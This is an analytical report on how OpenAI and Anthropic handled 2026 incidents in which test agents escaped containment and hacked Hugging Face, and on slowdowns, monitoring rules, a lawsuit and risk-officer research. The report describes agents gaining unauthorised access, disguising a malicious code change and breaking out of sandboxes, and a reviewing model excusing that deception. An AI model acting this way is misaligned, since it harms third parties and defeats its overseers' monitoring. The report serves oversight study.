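OpenAI acknowledged in its blog post that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident and that some signs "should have triggered" an earlier response. The technical report, published the same day, uses the softer wording "could have triggered".

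### 8 to 21 July: the attack and the stop

OpenAI apparently did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, from 11 to 13 July. It used automated monitors to examine models' written reasoning during many training runs, but had not turned them on for these hacking tests, which ran with some safeguards switched off. The company said it had closely monitored only the "highest risk workloads" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), which evidently did not include these tests.

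The biggest interruption to the attack came early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended them but doesn't know why, so the interruption may have been accidental.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody involved seems to have suspected that OpenAI's own models had caused it.

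On 19 July, another security alert flagged unusual use of administrator credentials inside OpenAI. Responders stopped the active ExploitGym runs and began disabling the test across the research environment, 22 days after on-call staff had advised against stopping it. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

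By then the company's top executives were receiving regular reports. The board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review, according to an OpenAI statement reported by Fortune (2026). On 23 July, journalists asked Brockman about the incident, but he declined to discuss it because the investigation was ongoing.

Carrying out the stop took longer than deciding on it. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family by 23 July, and it ended that model's training and use on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It was still building a tool to find and halt tests by type across the company. An engineer's authority to stop a model is much less effective if nobody has a complete list of where it is running.

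### The 30-minute rule

After the incident and a two-week pause in RL, OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule, under which staff are expected to pause an activity unless they can show that a severe alert about it is false. A monitor examines a model's reasoning and actions during training or testing and flags anything that looks like deception, sabotage or an attempt to get around a safeguard. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, such as a model crossing a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour, and they then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem.

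The two time limits add up to about an hour, which would have been fast enough to make a difference in July. METR counted 53 agents on the main message board three hours after the first message, and hundreds later joined the attack.

The rule's main improvement is that responders have to decide only whether an alert is false. On 27 June they had already established that the alert was real, but they also considered whether the activity was serious enough to justify a stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test.

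But this is true only if the alert counted as one of the most severe. The alert on 27 June concerned network probing and came from a security tool, while the published rule applies to alerts from monitors that examine reasoning. In August OpenAI was still working out how severe to rate each behaviour. A research leader who wanted fewer interruptions could achieve more by influencing those ratings than by arguing with a security engineer over a single alert.

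OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the test was favourable because OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. A page also doesn't guarantee a stop, since people received the alerts on 27 June and 5 July too.

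AI may also filter the alerts before anybody sees them. Brockman wrote in August that models do the first review of almost all OpenAI's security alerts, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the records, it found that the model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the reviewing model did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing model suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. OpenAI may well use a different model or better instructions for its alerts, but a reviewer with the same tendency could delay the page that starts the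 30 minutes.

### Disagreements and restarts

The rule doesn't settle disagreements between the three teams. It could mean that any unconvinced team can force a pause, because a divided group has not shown anything conclusively. This reading seems closest to the wording. It could also mean that the most senior person on the call can declare the alert false. OpenAI also "expects" a pause instead of making it automatic, and it has not named anyone who would be accountable for ignoring that expectation.

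The difference could be large. In the earlier example, each reviewer caught 60% of real dangers and raised a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. With three such reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated, the results would be:

| How the teams decide | Real dangers paused | Safe runs paused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one team can force a pause | 94% | 27% |
| Two of the three must want a pause | 65% | 3% |
| All three must want a pause | 22% | 0.1% |

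A lab could truthfully describe any of these as a decision by its safety, security and research teams. The first would interrupt more than a quarter of the safe runs that trigger a severe alert, which would constantly tempt research leaders to move to the second. OpenAI was at least working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds to a page.

Decisions to restart a run matter as much as decisions to stop one, since the attack on Hugging Face followed a restart. In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run "or approve restarting it", but it had not yet published them. The Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the repairs, but only as an adviser. In November, an OpenAI spokesperson said the steps the company had taken included a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. That should help staff recognise a problem like the one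 in late May, but deciding whether work can resume is a separate matter.

Whoever approves a restart also needs a realistic idea of what the models can do. Brockman admitted in August that OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. Anyone who underestimated them on 7 July would have expected the repairs to hold. The Next Web asked who at OpenAI now makes these estimates and whether that person can stop a launch, and reported that the company had not answered.

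One safeguard that would take little effort is to require the approver to read every earlier alert about the same model and sign a statement explaining why the behaviour will not recur. An approver who did this on 7 July should have found the alert from 27 June.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair business practices and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and attributes it to a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

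Bonta writes that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. The distinction may not matter for his purposes, but it is very important to anyone designing a lab, because people who ignore a warning need different incentives and people who miss it need better information. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response missed the signs. The on-call staff on 27 June are harder to classify because they saw the activity but misjudged it.

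The two sides also differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and its staff then contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI did not know about the attack until days after it had ended.

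OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the 80 may have been minor, but OpenAI still had many chances to learn how to pass warnings between teams.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July, including stronger safeguards and detailed reports. His first point is fair as a defence of the models' behaviour, since Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It is a weaker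 defence of how OpenAI handled its warnings, which was not an industry-wide problem in the same sense.

Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count them differently. The orders he wants could matter more, because a judge who required OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance might impose conditions on how it tests models, which no frontier AI law has done so far.

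### Would a different reporting line have helped?

Since March, OpenAI's security teams had reportedly answered to Brockman rather than to the head of research. So the company already had the most commonly recommended separation between security and research when these warnings were mishandled. A different reporting line would probably have affected each failure differently.

| Failure | Would a different boss have helped? | What else might have helped |
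|---|---|---|
| Signs seen in late May never reached the leaders of the July response | Probably not | A duty to report any unauthorised internet access to one central team |
| On-call staff advised against a stop on 27 June | Only if they feared the cost of stopping | A rule that a confirmed escape attempt ends the test |
| Tests restarted on 7 July | Possibly, if the approver was also responsible for finishing them | A review of all earlier alerts before any restart |
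| No monitor examined the agents' reasoning during the attack | Possibly, if someone outside research and product could insist on it | Monitoring as a condition of running the test |

Poor communication better explains the first failure, and more separation might have made it worse. If the team in May belonged to research, its warning had to pass from one department to another, and it could have been lost at any extra boundary. OpenAI's decision to centralise its incident response is consistent with this explanation.

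Better communication would not have prevented the lack of monitoring, because top executives had already received the two employees' e-mailed warning about it and had prioritized the schedule. A security chief with the power to forbid unmonitored tests might have made a difference, but one who merely reported to another of those executives probably would not have.

The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to judge without knowing who approved it. If the people running the tests approved it, the incident is a good example of the conflict of interest that worries advocates of separation. If the security team approved it, an independent check was already in place, but it failed because the team did not know what their colleagues had seen.

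## How OpenAI and Anthropic decided and announced training slowdowns in 2026

In July, staff stopped OpenAI's hacking tests in response to an alert. Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two slowdowns that allowed more time for debate than the July decision had. The companies explained their reasons in some detail but revealed little about who pushed for a slowdown, who resisted it and who made the final decision.

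### OpenAI's August pause

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model. It had just finished several days of tests and consulted experts, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which it published the next day. This is a demanding standard for a lab to apply to itself, because people who want to slow down don't have to prove that the model is dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

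On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed its two-week RL pause and the hold on its largest planned RL run, but did not say when the pause began. If the two weeks were already over, the pause began by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, which would make the July incident the more likely trigger. Yet OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had underscored how urgent they were (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's own post cited the incident, the Astra finding and rapid progress in its research as joint reasons.

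A lab that pauses because of an incident can resume once engineers have repaired the fault, but a lab that pauses to raise its standards has to decide how high they should be. OpenAI wanted to use smaller runs to study how the model behaved, confirm that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment before starting the largest run. It published no test score or date for ending the hold, and it is unclear whether the largest run has since started.

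When OpenAI moved the paused Astra work to better-protected systems, it put safety and alignment work first, so the people studying the model's dangers could resume before those trying to make it more capable.

### Anthropic's August pauses

Anthropic acted after two reports about its own models. On 30 July, it disclosed the three incidents in its contractor's test environment. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a more secure sandbox alone would not have solved the problem.

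Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. It then restarted the work in stages, resuming internal evaluations once the new escape classifier was running and the riskiest sandboxes had stronger isolation. Outside testers first had to commit to practices such as blocking internet access by default and having the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test began.

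By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed most RL training. Some risky environments were still waiting for a manual review, and others for an updated classifier. These conditions are more specific than OpenAI's, since someone with access could at least check whether a review had taken place. But how strict a manual review is depends on the reviewer, and Anthropic admitted that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for too long.

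### OpenAI's September pause

In early September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI paused training on its own. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) linked the pause to a containment failure on 20 September, separate from the July incident, and cited OpenAI's incident report.

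The scope of this pause is uncertain. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) offered two AI-generated summaries, neither of which is strong evidence. One described a halt since 20 September to all training, evaluation and tool use by OpenAI's top models, while the other mentioned only training. It is also unclear when the pause ended, what OpenAI required before restarting and who approved the restart.

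A second escape, about a month after OpenAI described its new safeguards, suggests that the safeguards were incomplete or too weak. It also shows why the conditions for restarting deserve as much attention as the decision to stop.

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, the company had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security "than we had at that time". Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred had caused the delay. Rojas noted that the delay did not affect the models already on sale.

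Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead. Part of the work is to replace outside components in Anthropic's software with code written by its own staff, to make the model weights harder to steal (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

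The passage gives a starting month but no test that Anthropic must pass first. If the security work isn't finished by January, somebody will have to argue for a further delay while the cluster is ready and the rest of the company is waiting. The words "at least" allow such a delay, but the passage doesn't name anyone responsible for arguing for it.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The advantage of a fixed wait over a case-by-case decision is that security and safety staff get the two weeks without having to persuade anybody. But if they find something worrying near the end of the wait, they still need someone with the power to extend it.

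The table sets out what is known about all four.

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | July incident, Astra finding and rapid research progress | Unauthorised actions by its models during outside tests | Separate containment failure | No incident; a higher standard for the next model |
| Scope | RL on the latest models intended for release; largest planned RL run; Astra work below the new security standard | Cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments for unreleased models | Training of the most capable models, possibly other uses too | Pretraining of the next model |
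| Length | Two weeks for RL; open-ended for the largest run | Several weeks for RL; less for internal evaluations | Unclear | At least six weeks |
| Stated cost | "Great cost and delays", with no total | None given | Unclear | Six weeks in a race where leads last months |
| Known decision-maker | None | None | None | None; Amodei wrote that "we" decided |
| Spokesperson | Unnamed staff; Altman also commented | None | Unclear | Amodei |
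| Channel | Press briefing and unsigned post | Unsigned post | Incident report | Chief executive's essay |
| Time from decision to disclosure | Probably two weeks or more for the RL pause; under a day for the Astra finding | Up to about a month | About a week | Unclear |
| Conditions for resuming | Evidence from smaller runs; stricter isolation and monitoring | New classifier, stronger isolation, manual reviews, rules for outside testers | Unclear | Better weight security and alignment, with no test given |
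| Outside checks | Promise to involve outside organisations | Review by METR planned | Unclear | Evaluators had begun work at the company |
| Status in early December | RL pause over; largest run unclear | Mostly resumed by 31 August | Unclear | Start planned for January |

### The security chief's part

Neither company's August post mentions a CISO or identifies anyone who made the decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Altman would have had the final say on Astra after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, but the framework is much less clear about who could order a two-week pause in RL on other models. At Anthropic, the decision to delay pretraining presumably reached Amodei, who announced it, but someone else may have proposed it. The public record doesn't show what role, if any, a CISO played in any of the four cases.

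It is also unclear when Anthropic made its decision. Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently decided", which could mean before or after 19 November, when, according to Ortutay, Anthropic made its stock market debut after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

The best evidence of security staff slowing research predates all four of these decisions. In early April, Anthropic's security team "proactively directed a company-wide effort" to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and staff were using so many autonomous agents that the old ways of controlling access no longer worked.

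The transfer of roughly 150 product engineers that spring was part of this effort. Product teams also stopped developing most new features. Engineers cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and set the computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most teams had met them by early summer. Written criteria partly address the problem at OpenAI, where the executive who lent engineers to security also needed them for product work.

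This shows that a security team can change a lab's priorities without a formal veto over training, though it is the company's own account, and the team could hardly have redirected 150 people from other departments without the chief executive's support. Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the incidents it reported in July took place. Giving the security team more power would not have helped much with this, because the team hadn't noticed the gap.

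The later move of more than 100 technical employees would be a more direct loss for research leaders, because it takes people away from building new models. Rojas described the transfers as part of the push for higher standards that accompanied the delay. Deutscher described them as planned, so some may not have happened by 30 November. It is also unclear how many of these employees, if any, would work for the security chief.

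### What a slowdown costs

Neither company has published the total cost of any of these slowdowns. The cluster in the 2 a.m. example cost $50,000 an hour, so leaving it idle for two weeks would waste $16.8 million. Pausing training on a cluster of that size would probably cost less, because the lab can use the chips for something else. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui reported. A lab with such a shortage gives up less by pausing a run, since it can use the chips to serve customers.

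Late releases could cost OpenAI far more. Altman said in August that the company still expected to release new models soon, but that the pause would delay later ones. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, or about $515 million a week. If a later model would have increased that by 10%, releasing it two weeks late would cost roughly $100 million in sales. OpenAI's operating loss had also widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in one quarter, and some investors were disappointed with its growth. That makes it less likely that the pause was purely for show, but how much OpenAI gave up is still a guess.

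Some readers of OpenAI's announcement suspected that labs might start blaming safety for training runs that had simply gone badly. A reader of StanislavKrym's post similarly asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend its computing power on RL anyway. Another replied that faking the delay after such a public statement would be so outrageous that someone would blow the whistle.

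The whistleblower argument works well against an outright lie but poorly when a delay has several causes. Suppose a lab plans to start a run on 20 November, but late chip deliveries prevent it from starting before 18 December. It starts on 4 January. The lab can truthfully announce a 45-day delay and mention its security work, although only the last 17 days were for the sake of safety. There is no evidence that this happened at Anthropic, but an outsider would need to have seen the original schedule before the lab announced the change to rule it out.

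### Three ways to announce a slowdown

When reporters asked about its motives on 18 August, OpenAI said the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the July incident. The company's post does not include this statement. Fortune attributed the answers to "the company", so readers could not tell whether they came from a research leader, a security leader or a press officer.

Unsigned posts contain much more technical detail. Anthropic's post describes how researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed RL environments to see how badly it would behave. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. This gives other labs a reason to pause and check their own environments. But the post doesn't identify anyone who approved Anthropic's conditions for restarting, so readers can't tell from it who was responsible if those conditions turn out to be too weak.

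Amodei promised the delay in an essay under his own name as chief executive, so his reputation will suffer if the January start turns out to have been the plan all along. But the delay is one passage in an essay of more than 4,000 words that also argues for new legislation, and essays are better suited to persuading readers than to keeping a record.

Any of these formats could include the date of the decision, who proposed and approved it, and whether the heads of research or security objected. Labs might reasonably fear that publishing objections would discourage executives from putting them in writing. They could avoid this by showing the details to an outside evaluator and publishing only the dates and job titles.

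How soon a lab discloses a slowdown also affects whether outsiders can influence it. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra within a day, when outsiders could still comment on what it should do next. It probably announced the two-week pause only after the pause was over. Anthropic's August post described a freeze on RL environments that had begun in April. By then, outsiders who thought the freeze should have lasted longer could no longer influence it.

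### Employees, evaluators and governments

In the summer, more than 1,100 AI workers, including leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the open letter Pacing the Frontier, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. Both companies endorsed the letter, and some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it.

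The letter complicates the argument that research leaders resist delay. A chief scientist could sincerely support a slowdown across all labs, which would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged, and still oppose one at only their own company, which would let rivals catch up. However, the signatories addressed their request to the government, and the tools they wanted would take time to build. The letter gave them no say in whether their employers' next training runs went ahead.

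In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a more immediate check in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the evaluators would come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Amodei said that the evaluators had begun work by the end of November and that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

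Such evaluators could settle the question about the January start, because they could see the original schedule and what the chips were doing. They have a right to be informed and can raise an alarm, but Amodei's description of their role includes no power to stop a run. They may also be limited in what they can tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions and disclose that the company had redacted material. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, though that is still better than relying on the company's alone.

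Government bodies have so far had more influence through testing than through orders. The UK AI Security Institute's August report was one of the two that preceded Anthropic's pauses, but the institute did not order Anthropic to stop anything. Some US lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill that month, according to a press report republished by Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

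AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when labs in a given jurisdiction develop AIs above a certain capability. The group, which writes about the risks of advanced AI, earlier published a plan that put an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but now thinks starting with domestic regulation may be better. A domestic rule could probably come sooner, though it would leave labs in other countries free to continue.

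### The charge of ad hoc decisions

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the August slowdowns a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also wanted companies to use the extra time to build the serious preventive controls he thought were still missing.

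"Ad hoc" seems a fair description. OpenAI's framework called for a halt if Astra was Critical, but neither company has pointed to a rule written beforehand that set how long any of the four slowdowns would last or what would end it. Adler's point about missing controls is harder to assess. Anthropic had its escape classifier and OpenAI was isolating its riskier work from the internet, so both companies had some preventive controls. But OpenAI's second containment failure, less than three weeks after his comments appeared, suggests he was right to doubt whether those controls were enough.

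Neither company appears to have answered Adler directly, but they largely agree with him on coordination. Anthropic wrote in August that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. Amodei said in September that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

Others object to the strategy behind the slowdowns. Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's good practices to attract the same staff and customers, and he believes this works better if Anthropic is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that trying to stay ahead also encourages everyone else to race, and that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". He thinks a six-week delay does little to offset years of competition. Amodei acknowledges the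 tension, but argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

By early December, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not appear to have announced comparable slowdowns. Meta had a similar reason to consider one, having disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. Any of the three may have paused work privately, as Anthropic did in April. If they didn't, OpenAI and Anthropic lost time relative to them by slowing down.

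### Who would enforce agreed limits

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would agree on the limits and have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to Deutscher, they also wrote that OpenAI had taken a step with its own next flagship model similar to Anthropic's delay.

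OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested basing such limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before RL begins. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea, each lab would adopt the common limits itself and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

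The lab would therefore decide whether it had reached the milestone. Frontier safety frameworks already work this way, but here the limits would be the same for every lab. A shared limit would make it easier to notice that a lab had crossed it, but the lab could still decide for itself that its safeguards were good enough.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. He would also require a risk assessment whenever a lab starts developing a new model, with outside checks by a federal agency or a government-licensed organisation. Those checks would include simulated attacks to test whether the lab can protect its weights. A CISO losing an internal argument could then point to a test the company had to pass.

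| Proposal | Who judges the safeguards | Who could stop a run |
|---|---|---|
| Common limits that each lab adopts | The lab | The lab |
| Embedded evaluators | The lab, with outsiders checking and reporting | The lab |
| Amodei's proposed legislation | The lab and a government agency or licensed auditor | The lab or the government |

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete pacing system would have to make up for. Loss also doesn't depend on RL, so a lab could stay within a limit while RL made its model more capable. Someone outside the research organisation should probably check whatever measure the labs choose, because Kaplan and Pachocki are both chief scientists, and the people who would calculate the loss work in the organisations they help to lead.

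## Surveys and statistical studies of risk and security officers

Four slowdowns at two companies are too few to show whether a security chief's reporting line changes decisions, especially since outsiders can't see what the security chiefs did. Researchers have done larger studies of AI experts' opinions, CISOs at ordinary companies, and chief risk officers at banks. The bank studies come closest to testing whether a risk officer's independence reduces risk, but their results conflict.

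### What AI governance experts thought in 2023

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts in spring 2023 what labs should do if they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at AI labs. Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85% agreed with each statement.

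| Labs should... | Share who agreed | Average, lab staff | Average, academics | Average, nonprofits and think tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92% | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Have a chief risk officer | 79% | 1.53 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management | 86% | 1.12 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Have at least two people make critical decisions | 84% | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
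| Protect themselves against espionage | 97% | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.67 |
| Eventually match the security of intelligence agencies | 88% | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.73 |

The researchers acknowledge that the high agreement partly results from general wording. Two people can support a pause for "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities but disagree about which capabilities those are. No statement covered who should decide on a pause or whom a CISO should report to, so the survey does not directly support separating security from research.

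Lab staff were less supportive of pausing than other respondents, as the conflict-of-interest argument predicts. They also favoured a chief risk officer, who belongs to management, over an audit team outside it, while academics favoured the audit team. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and only about a dozen academics took part. Lab staff agreed more than the other groups with the 50 statements overall, so they weren't opposed to safety measures in general.

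The statement that labs should treat internal use of a model much like a public release was among the less popular, with an average score of 1.0. Its weaker support looks like a mistake after July 2026, when a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Most respondents (87%) wanted labs to explain publicly how they make high-stakes decisions about models, which OpenAI and Anthropic still do only in part.

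Nobody appears to have asked experts the same questions again. The closest update, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), examines companies' documents instead of opinions. It gave Microsoft's framework no marks for having a central risk function or people who can challenge management on risk. It gave half marks for internal audit, because it was unclear whether the auditors would test the AI safeguards or only check that staff had followed procedure. A zero means that the framework doesn't mention the item, so Microsoft may well have such people anyway.

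### Whom CISOs report to

The security research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search published the newest large survey of CISOs in January 2026. Of the more than 600 security leaders who responded, 64% reported to an IT executive, according to Sweeney's *Majority of CISOs now hold executive level titles IANS reports*. Only 11% reported to the chief executive. Another 5% each reported to the chief financial officer, the chief risk officer and the legal department, according to CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026).

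Seniority makes a large difference to whom a CISO reports to. Among CISOs with executive-level titles at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, 44% reported to someone outside IT, according to Hunt Scanlon's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*. CISOs with higher titles also tend to have more senior bosses, so it would be hard to tell which gives them more influence.

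By contrast, the software company Splunk and the consultancy Oxford Economics found in 2025 that 82% of CISOs reported directly to the chief executive, up from 47% in 2023, according to Data Centre Solutions' *CISOs gain influence in the C-Suite and boardrooms worldwide*. The 2023 and 2025 surveys probably reached different kinds of companies, because a real rise of that size would mean that about two-thirds of the CISOs who reported to someone else in 2023 had switched to the chief executive within two years. The mix of industries alone could make a large difference. An earlier Splunk survey found that 34% of CISOs in financial services reported to the chief executive, compared with 84% in healthcare. An AI lab could therefore cite a survey to present almost any reporting line as normal.

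Most CISOs have access to the board, but their meetings are short. In a related IANS survey of 653 CISOs, 95% regularly updated the board and 72% met a board committee every quarter, according to IT Brew's *CISOs are meeting with board leaders but are they being heard* (2026). About half of those with quarterly meetings had 15 to 30 minutes each time, or one to two hours a year, and a quarter had less. SecurityBrief US reported that only 15% of CISOs took a direct part in setting strategy.

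News reports also said that only 30% of boards described their relationship with the CISO as strong and collaborative. That figure deserves little weight, because the directors' survey had just 17 respondents, according to Content Engine's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks*, so 30% is about five people. Albany CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) uses the same survey to suggest that good oversight depends less on how often a CISO reports than on the depth of the discussion and "clarity around decision rights". This is plausible, but such a small survey doesn't prove it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made decision rights clear for pauses in training.

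The headline results of these surveys don't include how often executives overrule their CISOs. Sweeney reported that 69% of CISOs were open to changing jobs within a year, but people also change jobs for reasons other than being overruled, such as better pay or a lighter workload. Asking CISOs directly how often they are overruled might still miss many disagreements, because those who expect to be overruled may never object.

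### Chief risk officers in the financial crisis

Listed banks publish much more than AI labs do about who manages their risks, and the 2007–2008 crisis tested them all at once. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) used banks' 2006 filings to find out whom their chief risk officers reported to. They compared the banks' stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008, adjusting for size, capital, the share of assets held as loans and other differences.

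Aebi and colleagues studied 85 banks, which lost 26% on average. Returns were about 24 percentage points higher than at comparable banks if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board, and about 28 points lower if the officer reported to the chief executive. The researchers concluded that the chief executive and the chief risk officer should be at the same level, ideally both reporting to the board.

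This counts against having a lab's CISO report to the chief executive, which the theoretical arguments seemed to favour. But only seven of the 85 banks had a chief risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven had lost a further 80% of its starting share price, the group's 24-point advantage would have shrunk to about 13 points.

The study also can't show whether a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive does better or worse than one who reports to the head of trading, the closest equivalent of a lab's research chief. The other 72 banks were presumably a mix of those whose chief risk officer reported to someone else and those that didn't have one.

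Having a chief risk officer on the executive board made no clear difference to returns. Having a separate risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a bank with a committee did better than one without only if the committee met at least seven times a year, and the average committee met four times. So a committee that rarely meets may be a sign that a bank doesn't take risk seriously.

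Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the power of risk managers over a longer period. Their sample of 72 banking groups held 78% of US banking assets in 2007. For each year, they built an index from six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
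- how the officer's pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average.

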